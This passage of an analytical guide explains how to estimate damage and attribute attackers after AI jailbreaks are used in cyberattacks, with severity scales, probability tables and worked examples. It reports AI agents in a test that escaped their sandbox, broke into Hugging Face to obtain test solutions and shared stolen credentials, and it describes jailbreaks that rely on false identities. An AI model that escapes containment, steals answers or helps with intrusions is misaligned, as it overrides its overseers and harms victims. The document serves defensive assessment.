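Parry and colleagues conclude that the virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The virologists may have forgotten how hard basic laboratory work is for a beginner. But the gap between the two columns matters most for a damage assessment, and the virologists estimated that fairly well. Their medians imply that models multiply the chance of success by about 1.3, close to Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of 1.4. The multiplier was 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole sample. So it makes sense to ask specialists how much a model helps, and to get the starting chance from trials or past cases where possible.

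The respondents' estimates of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. This agreement doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, since people who share their reasoning can also come to share a mistake. Asking respondents a few questions with known answers helps identify whose estimates deserve more weight.

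The respondents also expected harm to rise proportionally less than skill. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which models made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median estimate of the outbreak risk only roughly doubled. An assessor should be similarly careful when estimating harm from a gain in laboratory skill.

For cyberattacks, another option is to estimate which stages of the attack became cheaper. At Google DeepMind, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, argue that AI's main danger in this field is that it could sharply cut the cost of stages that used to demand a lot of time or skill. They developed a four-stage method for testing models:

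1. Choose a set of typical attacks. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven patterns.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most time, effort or knowledge, using records of past intrusions and estimates from experts.
3. Test how much a model reduces the cost of those stages, for example by measuring how long it takes and how often it succeeds compared with a person or an ordinary tool.
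4. Combine the results into a "cost differential score" for the model.

An assessor can apply the same reasoning to a single incident. Suppose, using invented figures, that an intrusion takes a criminal 400 hours without AI: 20 to research the target, 200 to find a way in, 60 to spread through the network and 120 to sort the stolen data. A jailbroken model that cuts the sorting to 10 hours saves 110 hours. One that halves the time needed to find a way in saves 100. The savings are nearly equal, but many people who could sort stolen data could never find a way in without AI. For them, the second model may make the attack possible, which a total in hours doesn't capture.

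As with any estimate of uplift, the assessor should measure these savings against the best other tools the criminal could have used. The hours are also uncertain. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the effort each stage takes are subjective and depend on context. They also expect attackers to adapt as the effort required changes, so a stage that took little effort before the jailbreak may become the bottleneck after it.

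## Who was the attacker, and how does doubt about that change the estimate?

The same answer from a jailbroken model can help a student, a criminal and a military laboratory by very different amounts, because they have different skills and alternatives to the model. But an assessor often starts with little more than an account name. Attribution can take months and sometimes fails, so the assessor usually has to estimate how much the attacker gained while still unsure who the attacker was.

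### From the account to the sponsor

Attribution has four levels. The account is the login or API key used to send the requests, and the person is whoever controlled it. The organization is the group, company or agency the person worked for. The sponsor is the state, if any, that ordered or paid for the work. An investigator can be certain about the account and know nothing about the rest, which often happens when a key is stolen.

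In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe attribution as a process with three layers rather than a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Technical analysts work out how the intrusion happened, operational analysts work out its overall design and the attacker's profile, and leaders and senior analysts judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one layer to the next, because investigators can use a log file to establish how an intruder got in but not what the intruder wanted.

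Rid and Buchanan describe how a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike linked a hacker's handle to a unit of the Chinese army. The handle, "cpyy", appeared in several coordinated intrusions, and registration data connected it to a man named Chen Ping. His online photo album had a folder called "office", with pictures of military hats and a building that the researcher located at the unit's headquarters in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several sources agree, though they note that other leading security firms are more skeptical of research into online personas.

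Proving state sponsorship usually takes evidence that no company has. When intruders stole data from the Pentagon, NASA and other US institutions in the late 1990s, investigators combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They could attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only after they had this additional evidence.

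### Evidence that attackers can fake or share

| Evidence | What it can suggest | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Which accounts have the same owner, and sometimes a name | Attackers use stolen cards, and resellers pay for many customers |
| Network addresses and servers | A location, or a link to earlier operations | Attackers rent or hijack other people's machines |
| Language | The operator's native language | Attackers can plant foreign words, and AI models write fluently in many languages |
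| Working hours | A time zone, or an office routine | Attackers can shift their schedule, and AI agents work through the night |
| Targets | Who would want the stolen material | Contractors serve several clients, and some targets are decoys |
| Reused tools | A shared developer or supplier | Many groups use the same public tools, and some buy or steal private ones |

Rid and Buchanan give examples of how useful this evidence can be. US prosecutors noted that five Chinese officers had set their servers to seek instructions only during Shanghai business hours, with a break for lunch. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that a spying program contained Spanish slang that a non-native speaker would probably not have used. Researchers linked the spying program Duqu to Stuxnet, which had sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, because the two shared code that few people could have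 obtained.

Rid and Buchanan also warn that working hours and language are easy to fake. Several clues are stronger evidence than one only if the attacker would have had to fake each separately. If the language setting, time zone and network address all come from one rented server, they are little more than one clue.

Mistakes are often better evidence, because the attacker didn't intend them. One French-speaking operator among the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates exposed the address of their own staging server. The same operator registered a web domain that imitated the French national police. Anthropic believes the domain was branding for a shop selling stolen payment cards, but an investigator might have taken it for bait in an espionage campaign.

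According to The Cipher Brief, attackers who plant false clues may be trying to weaken public confidence in the attribution, and with it the political will to respond. They may not expect to fool a well-equipped intelligence agency.

Investigators can mislead themselves too. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders. A developer may be similarly biased toward blaming a foreign intelligence service, because losing to one is less embarrassing than losing to an amateur.

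### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies use standard terms for this kind of doubt. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Directive 203, defines seven terms for likelihood: almost no chance (1–5 percent), very unlikely (5–20), unlikely (20–45), roughly even chance (45–55), likely (55–80), very likely (80–95) and almost certain (95–99).

Likelihood is how probable the analyst thinks a claim is, while confidence reflects how good the evidence and reasoning behind that judgment are. Suppose one assessor has seen a single login and thinks there is an even chance that the attacker was a criminal. Another has read six months of logs, found strong evidence on both sides, and also arrives at an even chance. The likelihood is the same, but the first estimate deserves less confidence because new evidence could easily change it.

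The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For example, "We have high confidence that the attacker was probably a state" is hard to interpret. It is clearer to write, "The attacker was likely a state. We have high confidence in this judgment because three independent sources support it." Analysts must also consider plausible alternative explanations and, where appropriate, identify what new evidence would change their minds.

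Directive 203 doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, so organizations write their own definitions. The security company Sophos reserves high confidence for judgments backed by consistent, high-quality reporting from multiple sources, with few gaps and little potential for deception. It notes that these judgments can still be wrong.

Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* notes a debate over whether the likelihood terms suit attribution, since the attack has already happened. They seem suitable, because the assessor is still unsure who did it, and a probability can express doubt about the past as well as the future. Governments rarely use such terms in public. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found only a few official attributions that stated a level of confidence or likelihood.

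### How AI changes the evidence

According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, investigators for decades took sophisticated operations as a sign of a state and crude ones as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable signal. In its 2026 collection, a lone hacktivist, scattered criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against many victims. Anthropic believes such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

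An attack's sophistication is probably still some evidence of who carried it out, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and most hacktivists may still be unable to do what this one did. But Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts also suggests that this evidence is weak, since the least skilled actors used nearly as many techniques as the most skilled.

Rid and Buchanan argued that a non-state group was unlikely to have built Stuxnet, partly because its makers would have needed the right centrifuges to test it on. An AI model can write the code but can't supply the centrifuges. When judging who the attacker was, an assessor should therefore still give more weight to laboratories, hardware, inside information and money than to clever software.

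AI also weakens the evidence from reused code. Attackers can have a model write new tools for each operation, which hides the link between their operations. Two unrelated attackers who ask the same model for the same tool may receive similar code, and an investigator could mistake them for one group.

Developers can see the attacker's prompts, which are evidence that ordinary investigators rarely get. Rid and Buchanan observe that attack code seldom reveals a motive. Prompts often reveal one because the attacker has to explain to the model what they want.

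Attackers have a strong reason to lie in their prompts, since they often get past the safeguards by claiming a false identity. Someone who claims to be testing their employer's network may be telling the truth, but an investigator can learn more from which files the person uploads and what they do with the results than from the claim itself. If the supposed employer changes every two days and the person asks how to sell the data, the claim is probably false.

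### Working through GTG-20006

The Russian-speaking operators whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-20006 left much more evidence of their aims than of their identity. They targeted more than 20 organizations, including ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and defense companies, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and spent several days taking apart stolen software for a drone's vision system. They also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach guests with ties to Ukraine, and took over the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

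Anthropic could see much of this work directly in the accounts, but it doesn't publish any payment or network records that connect them. It identifies one operator, a Russian speaker who uses the handle "JackPoterz", but doesn't give a real name.

Anthropic says its attribution to an organization is "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. As for the sponsor, Anthropic calls the operator's methods and targets "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage".

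"Consistent with" is a weak phrase, because the same evidence can be consistent with several explanations. Anthropic gives no likelihood or confidence level here, although it claimed high confidence when it attributed GTG-1002 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its heading for the case is "Russian espionage", which is firmer than the text below it.

A Russian contractor or a different Russian agency might choose the same targets, so these alternatives are much harder to rule out than criminals or another country posing as Russia. Criminals might have wanted some of what the operators took, such as more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. But they would have had less reason to spend days studying a drone's vision system, and Anthropic mentions no ransom demand. Another country would have had to keep up the disguise in the operators' language, methods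 and choice of targets. The sponsor is therefore more certain than the organization in this case, although the organization is usually the more certain of the two.

In July 2026, Microsoft described the same method of attacking hotel guests, which supports Anthropic's account of the campaign. It may give less support to the link with Midnight Blizzard. If Anthropic relied on public reporting for that link, its agreement with the reporting is not independent evidence.

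An assessor could express the remaining doubt as a series of conditional probabilities. Suppose, using invented figures rather than Anthropic's, that there is a 97 percent chance the accounts belonged to one team, a 90 percent chance that such a team worked for the Russian state, and a 70 percent chance that a single team working for Russia was Midnight Blizzard. The chance of a single team working for Russia is then 0.97 × 0.90, or about 87 percent, and the chance that this team was Midnight Blizzard is about 61 percent. In the terms of Directive 203, it is "almost certain" that the accounts belonged to one team, "very likely" that they belonged to one team working for Russia, and "likely" that this team was Midnight Blizzard.

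Doubt about which organization ran the campaign affects the uplift estimate more than doubt about which country was behind it. Spies were rebuilding their malware to avoid detection long before AI, so an established agency with its own programmers probably gained mostly speed when Claude took over this work, but a small contractor might not have been able to run the campaign at all without Claude.

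### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, investigators had thousands of recorded actions from an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, but still did not know who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intruder who used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, then spread through several internal clusters over a weekend.

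Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. It could tell which credentials the agents had touched, and it found no evidence that they had tampered with public models. It did not know which model the agents used, but suggested that it may have been a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

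Both guesses were wrong. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, so no jailbreak was involved. The models escaped from their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's solutions, and broke in to get them.

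The two companies made the connection only by comparing evidence. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on July 17, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an internal alert led OpenAI staff to an outside account that the agents had used for storage. On July 20, the staff found Hugging Face credentials there and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would have been ambiguous, since an intruder could have hijacked the server.

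Hugging Face had unusually good evidence. According to its later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the agents' own logs, which it had recovered from an outside computer that the agents used as a base. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test or to a similar one. The choice of datasets was a clue to the motive, but a rival researcher or a thief might have wanted the same files.

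Only OpenAI's records could show what task the agents had, which safeguards were off and which models were involved. An unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller part. The records also showed that agents in separate test runs had shared stolen credentials through an improvised message board inside OpenAI's network.

Palmer (2026) reports in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said afterwards that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated. The July 16 disclosure doesn't mention this suspicion. The reasoning is still sensible, because when an AI agent carries out an attack, its sophistication may be stronger evidence about the model than about the person or organization using it.

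An assessor estimating the damage on July 16 might have suspected criminals, activists or foreign states, and would have been wrong in each case. The assessor might also have credited a jailbreak with abilities that came mainly from a model no outsider could use. It therefore makes sense to reserve some probability for possibilities not on the assessor's list.

Learning who the attacker was also changed the estimate of what it could still do. On July 16, an unknown and possibly hostile group seemed to hold stolen credentials and internal data. By the end of the month, OpenAI had shut down the research model and was helping Hugging Face investigate. The intrusion was just as serious, but the danger of a second attack by the same intruder was much smaller.

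### Averaging over possible attackers

When the attacker's identity is uncertain, the assessor can estimate the uplift for each plausible type of attacker and weight each estimate by that type's probability. In an invented example, someone has used a jailbroken model to prepare a break-in at a particular hospital.

| Possible attacker | Probability | Chance of success without the jailbreak | Chance with it | Uplift |
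|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 60% | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| Skilled criminal | 30% | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| State team | 10% | 80% | 83% | 3 points |

The average uplift is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.5 percentage points.

Suppose the assessor then finds that the user repeatedly corrected errors in the model's code and asked about ransom payments. The assessor judges that a skilled criminal is four times as likely as a novice to do this, and twice as likely as a state team. The probabilities become 30 percent for the novice, 60 percent for the criminal and 10 percent for the state team. The average rises by about half, to 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.9 points, although the model's answers are the same.

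No attacker in the table gains 4.5 or 6.9 points, so the assessor should report the separate figures along with the average. The overall chance of success matters too. If the attacker turns out to be the state team, the jailbreak matters less because the uplift falls from 6.9 points to 3, but the hospital is in much more danger because the chance of a break-in rises from about 27 percent to 83 percent.

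The table also shows which doubts are worth resolving. Mistaking a novice for a skilled criminal changes the uplift by eight points, compared with only one for mistaking a novice for a state team. The assessor needs to know the attacker's skills, resources and alternatives, and can often judge these from the logs without learning who the attacker is. The uplift is the same whichever of two equally capable government teams was responsible.

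An unlikely type of attacker can still have a large effect on the estimate. If there were a 5 percent chance that the user was a hospital employee with a valid login but no hacking skill, and the model raised such a person's chance of success by 60 percentage points, this possibility would add 3 points to the average. That is twice what the novice and the state team contribute together in the original table.

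Vague wording also makes the estimate less precise. If the assessor knows only that the attacker was "likely" a skilled criminal, the probability could be from 55 to 80 percent. If the remainder is split three to one between the novice and the state team, the average uplift could be from about 6.5 to 8.5 points.

People often skip this step and assume one type of attacker. Eichensehr (2020) points out that judges in data breach lawsuits, when assessing the victims' risk of harm, have assumed that the hackers were criminals intent on fraud. If the hackers were spies who wanted to track a few officials, most of the other people in the stolen files would face much less risk of fraud.

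### When attribution can wait

How much attribution is needed depends on the decision, as Lin (2016) argues in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. A developer can likewise repair its safeguards and warn victims without knowing who the attacker is. It needs only the first level of attribution to ban an account.

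Punishing an attacker requires knowing much more. Kuehn (2023) describes high-confidence attribution as a precondition for holding attackers accountable through indictments or sanctions. Some crimes also depend on purpose. Under US law, as Eichensehr notes, stealing a trade secret counts as economic espionage only if the thief intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or its agents.

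The reaction to the Hugging Face attack also depended on who was behind it. Schneier argued that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company, and asked why OpenAI was not facing charges under US computer-crime law. Hugging Face's records could not show what anyone at OpenAI had intended. OpenAI's report describes the intrusion as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the test.

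Waiting can also protect the investigation. Rid and Buchanan recount that the operators of the Spanish-language spying program dismantled it within an hour of Kaspersky's report. An assessor can privately send victims the technical details they need and leave any public accusation until later. Even a private warning can reach the attacker, though. GTG-20006 was copying its victims' mailboxes, so a phone call would have been safer than an email.

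## How are the findings combined into one estimate?

By this stage, an assessor has uncertain findings about what the model supplied, how much the logs missed, what the attacker could have done without the model and who the attacker was. Decision-makers usually want a single judgement. A severity scale rates the jailbreak technique with a level or a number, so the assessor still has to combine the evidence about the people who used it.

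### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July 2026. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners working on it. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each to be several times as serious as the one below it.

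The assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The table combines Anthropic's draft with the descriptions in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
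| Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how much effort it takes to produce a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily a threat actor can get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

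Capability gain depends on whether the output helps people who are already good at hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how good someone has to be at prompting AI models.

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a basic database attack that common tutorials already teach is CJS-0.

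The calculated level is a floor, so the assessor may raise it but not lower it. Anthropic lists three possible reasons to raise it:

- One output is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with other unrepaired weaknesses.

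The exception for a single dangerous output matters because a jailbreak that works on only one flaw scores zero for breadth. Without the exception, a jailbreak might appear fairly minor even if it gave a group eleven lines describing an extremely valuable flaw.

The floor rule makes sense for deciding how urgently to repair a safeguard, since missing a dangerous jailbreak can do great harm, although the Fable 5 shutdown did harm too. The rule is less suitable for estimating damage because it lets the assessor correct errors in only one direction.

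The draft already has a successor or a competitor. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a CVSS-style system covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes, so the industry seems to be nearing agreement on what to rate.

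### The CNAS axes and the 0DIN formula

CNAS proposed its own four axes in June 2026, for use by the US government:

- **Universality** is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, for many in one domain, or across several domains.
- **Depth** is whether it works for a single reply, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- **Unlocks** is how dangerous the resulting content is, from things people can already get to severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach.
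- **Diffusion** is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

CNAS assigns no points or weights. It recommends a stronger and faster response when the risk is higher, from repairing the jailbreak to cutting off public access. Two officials could therefore agree on every axis and still disagree about the overall severity, but they would know where they disagreed, which a total score can hide. Depth is also a useful addition, because none of Anthropic's axes covers it directly.

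0DIN, a company that pays researchers for reports of jailbreaks, uses a formula instead. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each technique a score from 0 to 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × quality)

"Vendors" and "models" are the shares of the tested companies and models on which the jailbreak works. "Subjects" is the share of tested topics on which it works, or zero if it can't be adapted to different categories of content. "Quality" is the average quality of the output, from 0 to 1.

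*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes a March 2026 revision that brought the number of active tests for rating quality to seven. The tests cover illegal drugs, nerve agents, anthrax, misuse of gene editing and copyrighted text. 0DIN uses the resulting scores to sort the hundreds of reports it receives each month.

### One jailbreak on three scales

These systems can rate the same jailbreak very differently. For example, a hypothetical jailbreak circulates in a private criminal forum and works on two models from one developer, usually on the second or third attempt. It gets the models to help with most stages of a network intrusion, including long tasks they carry out on their own, but not with anything involving weapons or drugs. Skilled criminals could do most of this with other tools, but more slowly.

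Anthropic's draft caps capability gain at 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that the other axes also run from 0 to 4 and that each level covers four points of the total, so a total of 1 to 4 is CJS-1 and 13 to 16 is CJS-4.

| System | Ratings of the invented jailbreak | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CJS, simplified | Capability gain 2, breadth 3, ease 3, discoverability 2 | 10 points, or CJS-3 (high) |
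| CNAS | Many prompts in one domain; long agentic tasks; mostly capabilities that are already available; groups that share methods | No total |
| 0DIN | 1 of 5 vendors, 2 of 10 models, one category of content, 80 percent quality | 10 × (0.05 + 0.03 + 0 + 0.24) = 3.2 out of 10 |

The 0DIN score is low mainly because the jailbreak affects one company's models and one category of content. That is reasonable for measuring the whole industry's exposure, but an attacker needs only one vulnerable model. The standard tests also don't cover cyberattacks, so the assessor would have to build a test before scoring this jailbreak.

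A second invented jailbreak makes every tested model recite a chapter of a famous novel with 90 percent accuracy, and does nothing else. Its score is 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.27) = 6.7, more than twice that of the jailbreak that helps criminals break into networks. 0DIN says it aims to measure how dangerous the output is, but its formula rates the output only on detail and accuracy, not on the harm it could do or whether the attacker could have found it elsewhere.

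### What severity scales leave out

None of these systems records who used the jailbreak or what they kept. The invented jailbreak is rated CJS-3 whether nobody has used it or a hundred criminals have used it for a month. Some of the axes also matter less after exploitation. An attacker who has used the technique has already found it, so discoverability helps the assessor estimate the risk from future attackers but not what this one gained.

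Software security has had the same problem with CVSS. Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS score doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. It cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. Resilient Cyber expects jailbreak scores to need similar context, since the same technique is far more dangerous against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot.

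Other scales rate incidents instead of techniques. A British scale that IT Brew (2025) describes rates cyber events by how many organizations lost at least £1,000 and how much they lost in total. CSIS's *A Cyberattack Severity Classification Framework for the Republic of Korea* describes a way to sort incidents by the attacker's observed actions, from preparation to effect, and by the intended consequence. These scales are useful for measuring harm and setting priorities. But an incident in which an attacker has copied a powerful tool and not yet used it would rate very low on the British scale. The AI Risk Enablement Score accounts for potential harm, but it doesn't measure uplift.

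### Adding scores on an exponential scale

Adding points can be correct on a scale whose levels grow exponentially, because scores on such a scale work like logarithms. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities they represent. If one jailbreak helps an attacker three times as much as another and works on three times as many tasks, it is reasonable to call it nine times as serious. Adding the scores gives this result as long as one point represents the same multiple on every axis.

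That condition is hard to meet. Anthropic says only that each CJS level is "several times" as serious as the last. If that factor is five, each point in the simplified version multiplies the seriousness by the fourth root of 5, or about 1.5, because four points make one level. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain is then only about 3.3 times as serious as an otherwise identical one that scores 1. That seems far too small a difference between a small gain and expert-level output with severe consequences. Giving capability gain a larger share of the total would help.

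Jailbreaks with equal totals can also differ greatly in seriousness. Suppose jailbreak A scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three axes, while jailbreak B scores 4 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others, so both total 10 points. If each point of capability gain actually makes a jailbreak ten times as serious and each point on any other axis only doubles its seriousness, B is 125 times as serious as A.

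Averaging the levels of several jailbreaks is also a mistake. With each level five times as serious as the one below it, a CJS-1 and a CJS-3 jailbreak together are 2.6 times as serious as two CJS-2 jailbreaks, even though both pairs average CJS-2.

A severity score is most useful for deciding which jailbreak to repair first. To estimate damage, the assessor needs quantities with real units, such as accounts, percentages and successful attacks.

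### From accounts to extra attacks

Suppose investigators learn that members of the private forum used the jailbreak to try to break into hospitals. The assessor has three estimates, all invented:

- 99 accounts used the jailbreak, including some that the developer never detected.
- 40 percent of these accounts received output that worked.
- Working output raised the chance of a successful break-in by 4.5 percentage points, averaged over novices, skilled criminals and state teams.

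99 × 0.40 × 0.045 ≈ 1.8

The jailbreak therefore led to about 1.8 extra successful attacks. This estimate assumes that each account belongs to a different person, that each person attacks one hospital, and that the three types of attacker occur in the same proportions as in the earlier example.

Investigators would find many more break-ins than that, perhaps 16 by people who had used the jailbreak. In the earlier example, the attackers' average chance of success without the jailbreak was 14.6 percent, so about 14 of the 99 would have broken in anyway. Blaming the jailbreak for all 16 break-ins would overstate its effect about ninefold.

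The figure of 1.8 is also an average over the possible outcomes. Even if all three estimates were exactly right, there would be about a one in six chance that the jailbreak led to no extra break-ins.

### Why multiplying the extremes exaggerates the range

None of the three estimates is exact, so suppose the assessor gives each one a 90 percent range, with a 5 percent chance that the true value is lower and a 5 percent chance that it is higher. The ranges are 85 to 160 accounts, 20 to 60 percent of those accounts with working output, and an uplift of 1 to 12 percentage points. The range for accounts extends further above the estimate than below it because the developer's detection methods may miss the same accounts.

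The simplest way to combine the ranges is to multiply the three lowest values together, and then the three highest:

85 × 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.2

160 × 0.60 × 0.12 ≈ 11.5

A range of 0.2 to 11.5 is too wide, because all three estimates would have to be badly wrong in the same direction for the result to reach either end. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three true values are below their ranges is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. A reader who takes this for a 90 percent range will greatly underestimate how much the assessor knows.

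A Monte Carlo simulation avoids this problem. The computer draws a random value for each input from a distribution that fits its range, multiplies the three values, and repeats this thousands of times. The assessor sorts the results and discards the lowest and highest 5 percent. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the remaining results run from about 0.35 to 5.6 extra attacks. The median is 1.4 and the mean is 2.0. Both differ from the simple estimate of 1.8 because the inputs' best estimates are not exactly in the middle of their ranges.

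The assessor can also vary one input at a time to see which one causes most of the uncertainty.

| Input | Range | Extra attacks if only this input varies | Share of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 85–160 | 1.5–2.9 | 5% |
| Accounts with working output | 20–60% | 0.9–2.7 | 16% |
| Average uplift | 1–12 points | 0.4–4.8 | 79% |

(The last column gives each input's share of the variance of the result's logarithm.)

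Uplift contributes most of the uncertainty because the top of its range is 12 times the bottom, while for accounts the top is less than twice the bottom. Counting the accounts perfectly would hardly change the final range. But if replay comparisons and expert estimates narrowed the uplift to between 3 and 6 points, the final range would shrink to about 0.8 to 3.5 extra attacks. The assessor should therefore spend the next month on the baseline rather than on searching for more accounts.

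This advice depends on the range for accounts reflecting the assessor's actual uncertainty. If the assessor thought there could be as many as 1,000 accounts, the number of accounts would contribute about as much uncertainty as the uplift.

### Accounts, attackers and correlated errors

The calculation counts each account as a separate attacker, but one person may hold several accounts. Suppose the 99 accounts belong to 33 people with three accounts each, and each person still attacks one hospital. If the accounts succeed independently, 78 percent of the people get working output from at least one of their accounts, and the estimate falls to 33 × 0.78 × 0.045, or about 1.2 extra attacks. The estimate can also be too low, because a dozen customers may share one reseller's account. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts has a similar limitation, since Anthropic summarized each account's activity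 separately.

The inputs may also be related. Multiplying the average share of accounts with working output by the average uplift is correct only if the people who get working output gain about as much from it as everyone else would. Skilled criminals may be better at both getting working output and using it. In another invented version, 20 percent of the novices, 75 percent of the skilled criminals and 55 percent of the state teams get working output. The overall share is still 40 percent, but most of the working output now goes to the criminals, who gain 10 points each, so the estimate rises from 1.8 to 2.6 extra attacks. Where possible, the assessor should calculate the estimate separately for each type of attacker and add the results.

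Errors in the estimates can also be related. For example, the same specialists may have judged both whether the output worked and how much it helped. If they overrate the model, both figures will be too high. If these two errors always moved together, the 90 percent range would widen from 0.35–5.6 to about 0.2–8.6. If the errors in all three inputs always moved together, the range would be 0.2–11.5, the same as from multiplying the extremes. The errors are probably partly related, so it helps to run the simulation once with independent errors and once with fully dependent ones.

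### A separate line for the worst case

An average describes the damage poorly when there is a small chance of a catastrophe. In an invented example, each extra break-in costs a hospital $2 million, so the 1.8 extra break-ins cost $3.6 million. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that one of the attackers disables a supplier that hundreds of hospitals depend on, causing $10 billion in losses. That chance adds $10 million to the expected loss, nearly three times as much as the ordinary break-ins. The expected loss is then $13.6 million, but the actual loss will probably be a few million dollars and could be billions.

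A simulation can miss a rare disaster. If the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each run, it has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs, and a 90 percent range would leave it out even if it did appear. The assessor should therefore describe it on a separate line, with its own probability and the steps that would have to happen first.

OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* studies the worst case directly. Before releasing an open-weight model in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a determined attacker might. This version still performed worse than o3, a commercial OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk threshold for biology. Someone else might still find a better training method, but the test is much stronger evidence than an assumption. After a jailbreak,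 a developer could similarly remove all safeguards from the affected model and test how far it can help with the attacker's project.

The worst case also has to be plausible. In the hospital example, the assessor might ask which attackers had shown interest in suppliers, whether any of them had the necessary skill, and whether the suppliers had backups.

### The form of the report

The final report should separate what the assessor observed from what they inferred. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on its own models is a partial precedent. It divides its case on misaligned models into numbered claims that use terms such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and it includes a list of limitations and an overall assessment. A damage assessment could be much shorter. The table shows one possible form, using the invented hospital case.

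| Part | Entry for the hospital case |
|---|---|
| Observed facts | The developer has identified 80 accounts that used the jailbreak. Hospitals have confirmed 11 break-ins by their users. |
| Best estimate | The jailbreak led to about 2 extra break-ins, with a 90 percent range of 0.35 to 5.6, compared with the best alternative tools available at the time. It is likely that there was at least one. About 20 of the users still have working tools. |
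| Plausible worst case | An attacker disables a major hospital supplier. This is almost certainly not going to happen, with a probability of about 1 in 1,000. |
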